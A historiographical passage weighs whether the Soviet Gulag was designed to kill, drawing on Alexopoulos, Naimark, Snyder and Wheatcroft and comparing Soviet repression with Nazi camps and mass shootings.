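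Golfo Alexopoulos sees a much harsher purpose in the camps. In her article for the Hoover Institution, she writes that the Gulag's top officials designed the system that wore prisoners out and then released the dying. Her best evidence is the rules for handling sick prisoners. Nakonechnyi reads her as saying that the goal was total exploitation, not killing. If that reading is right, she is describing death as an accepted result of the rules. Her critics reply that no document shows Stalin planning mass starvation in the camps, and that deaths rose and fell with the food supply. These are reasons to doubt that killing was the aim, but much weaker reasons to doubt that the Gulag's leaders knew what their rules did to weak prisoners.

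Releases and falling death rates cannot by themselves rule out an intention to kill. The German army freed some Soviet prisoners of war while it was starving others, and the death rate of registered concentration camp prisoners fell in 1943 while the SS was gassing Jews on arrival.

The Soviet figures after 1947 are stronger evidence that the leadership did not want its prisoners dead, because the state was no longer also killing people on the scale of 1937. Recorded deaths in the camps fell while the number of prisoners grew. The government abolished the death penalty in May 1947 and restored it in January 1950 for treason, espionage and sabotage. But these years cannot show what Stalin intended in 1937, when he had hundreds of thousands of people shot, or whether he accepted the deaths of 1942 and 1944 in pursuit of other aims.

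Comparing one camp system with another also leaves out much of the killing. David-Fox (2019), in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, notes that scholars long studied the Gulag as a bounded network of remote camps. In Eurozine's *Holocaust*, Snyder argues that Auschwitz and the Gulag are poor symbols for Nazi and Soviet mass killing, because looking only at them omits some 12 million victims in the lands between Germany and Russia. Wheatcroft also thinks historians should compare Auschwitz with the NKVD's mass shootings, not with the Gulag.

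That comparison is fairer, but large differences remain. Naimark accepts the historian Richard Evans's point that there was no Soviet Treblinka, built to murder people on arrival. But he rejects some of the contrasts that the sociologist Paul Hollander drew between the two regimes, including the claim that Nazi racial categories were permanent while Soviet categories of enemies kept changing. Naimark answers that the police deported every Chechen and Ingush they could find, including soldiers serving with distinction, because each Soviet passport recorded its holder's nationality.

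Naimark largely concedes another of Hollander's contrasts, that Communist regimes did not set out to murder children. Many children died in Soviet exile, on the trains and in orphanages, and he thinks the leadership's indifference to them belongs in any indictment. But in the Polish operation of 1937 and 1938, the NKVD mostly shot men. It had orders to send their wives to the Gulag, and it put children under fifteen in its orphanages, whereas the SS at Treblinka killed children along with their parents.
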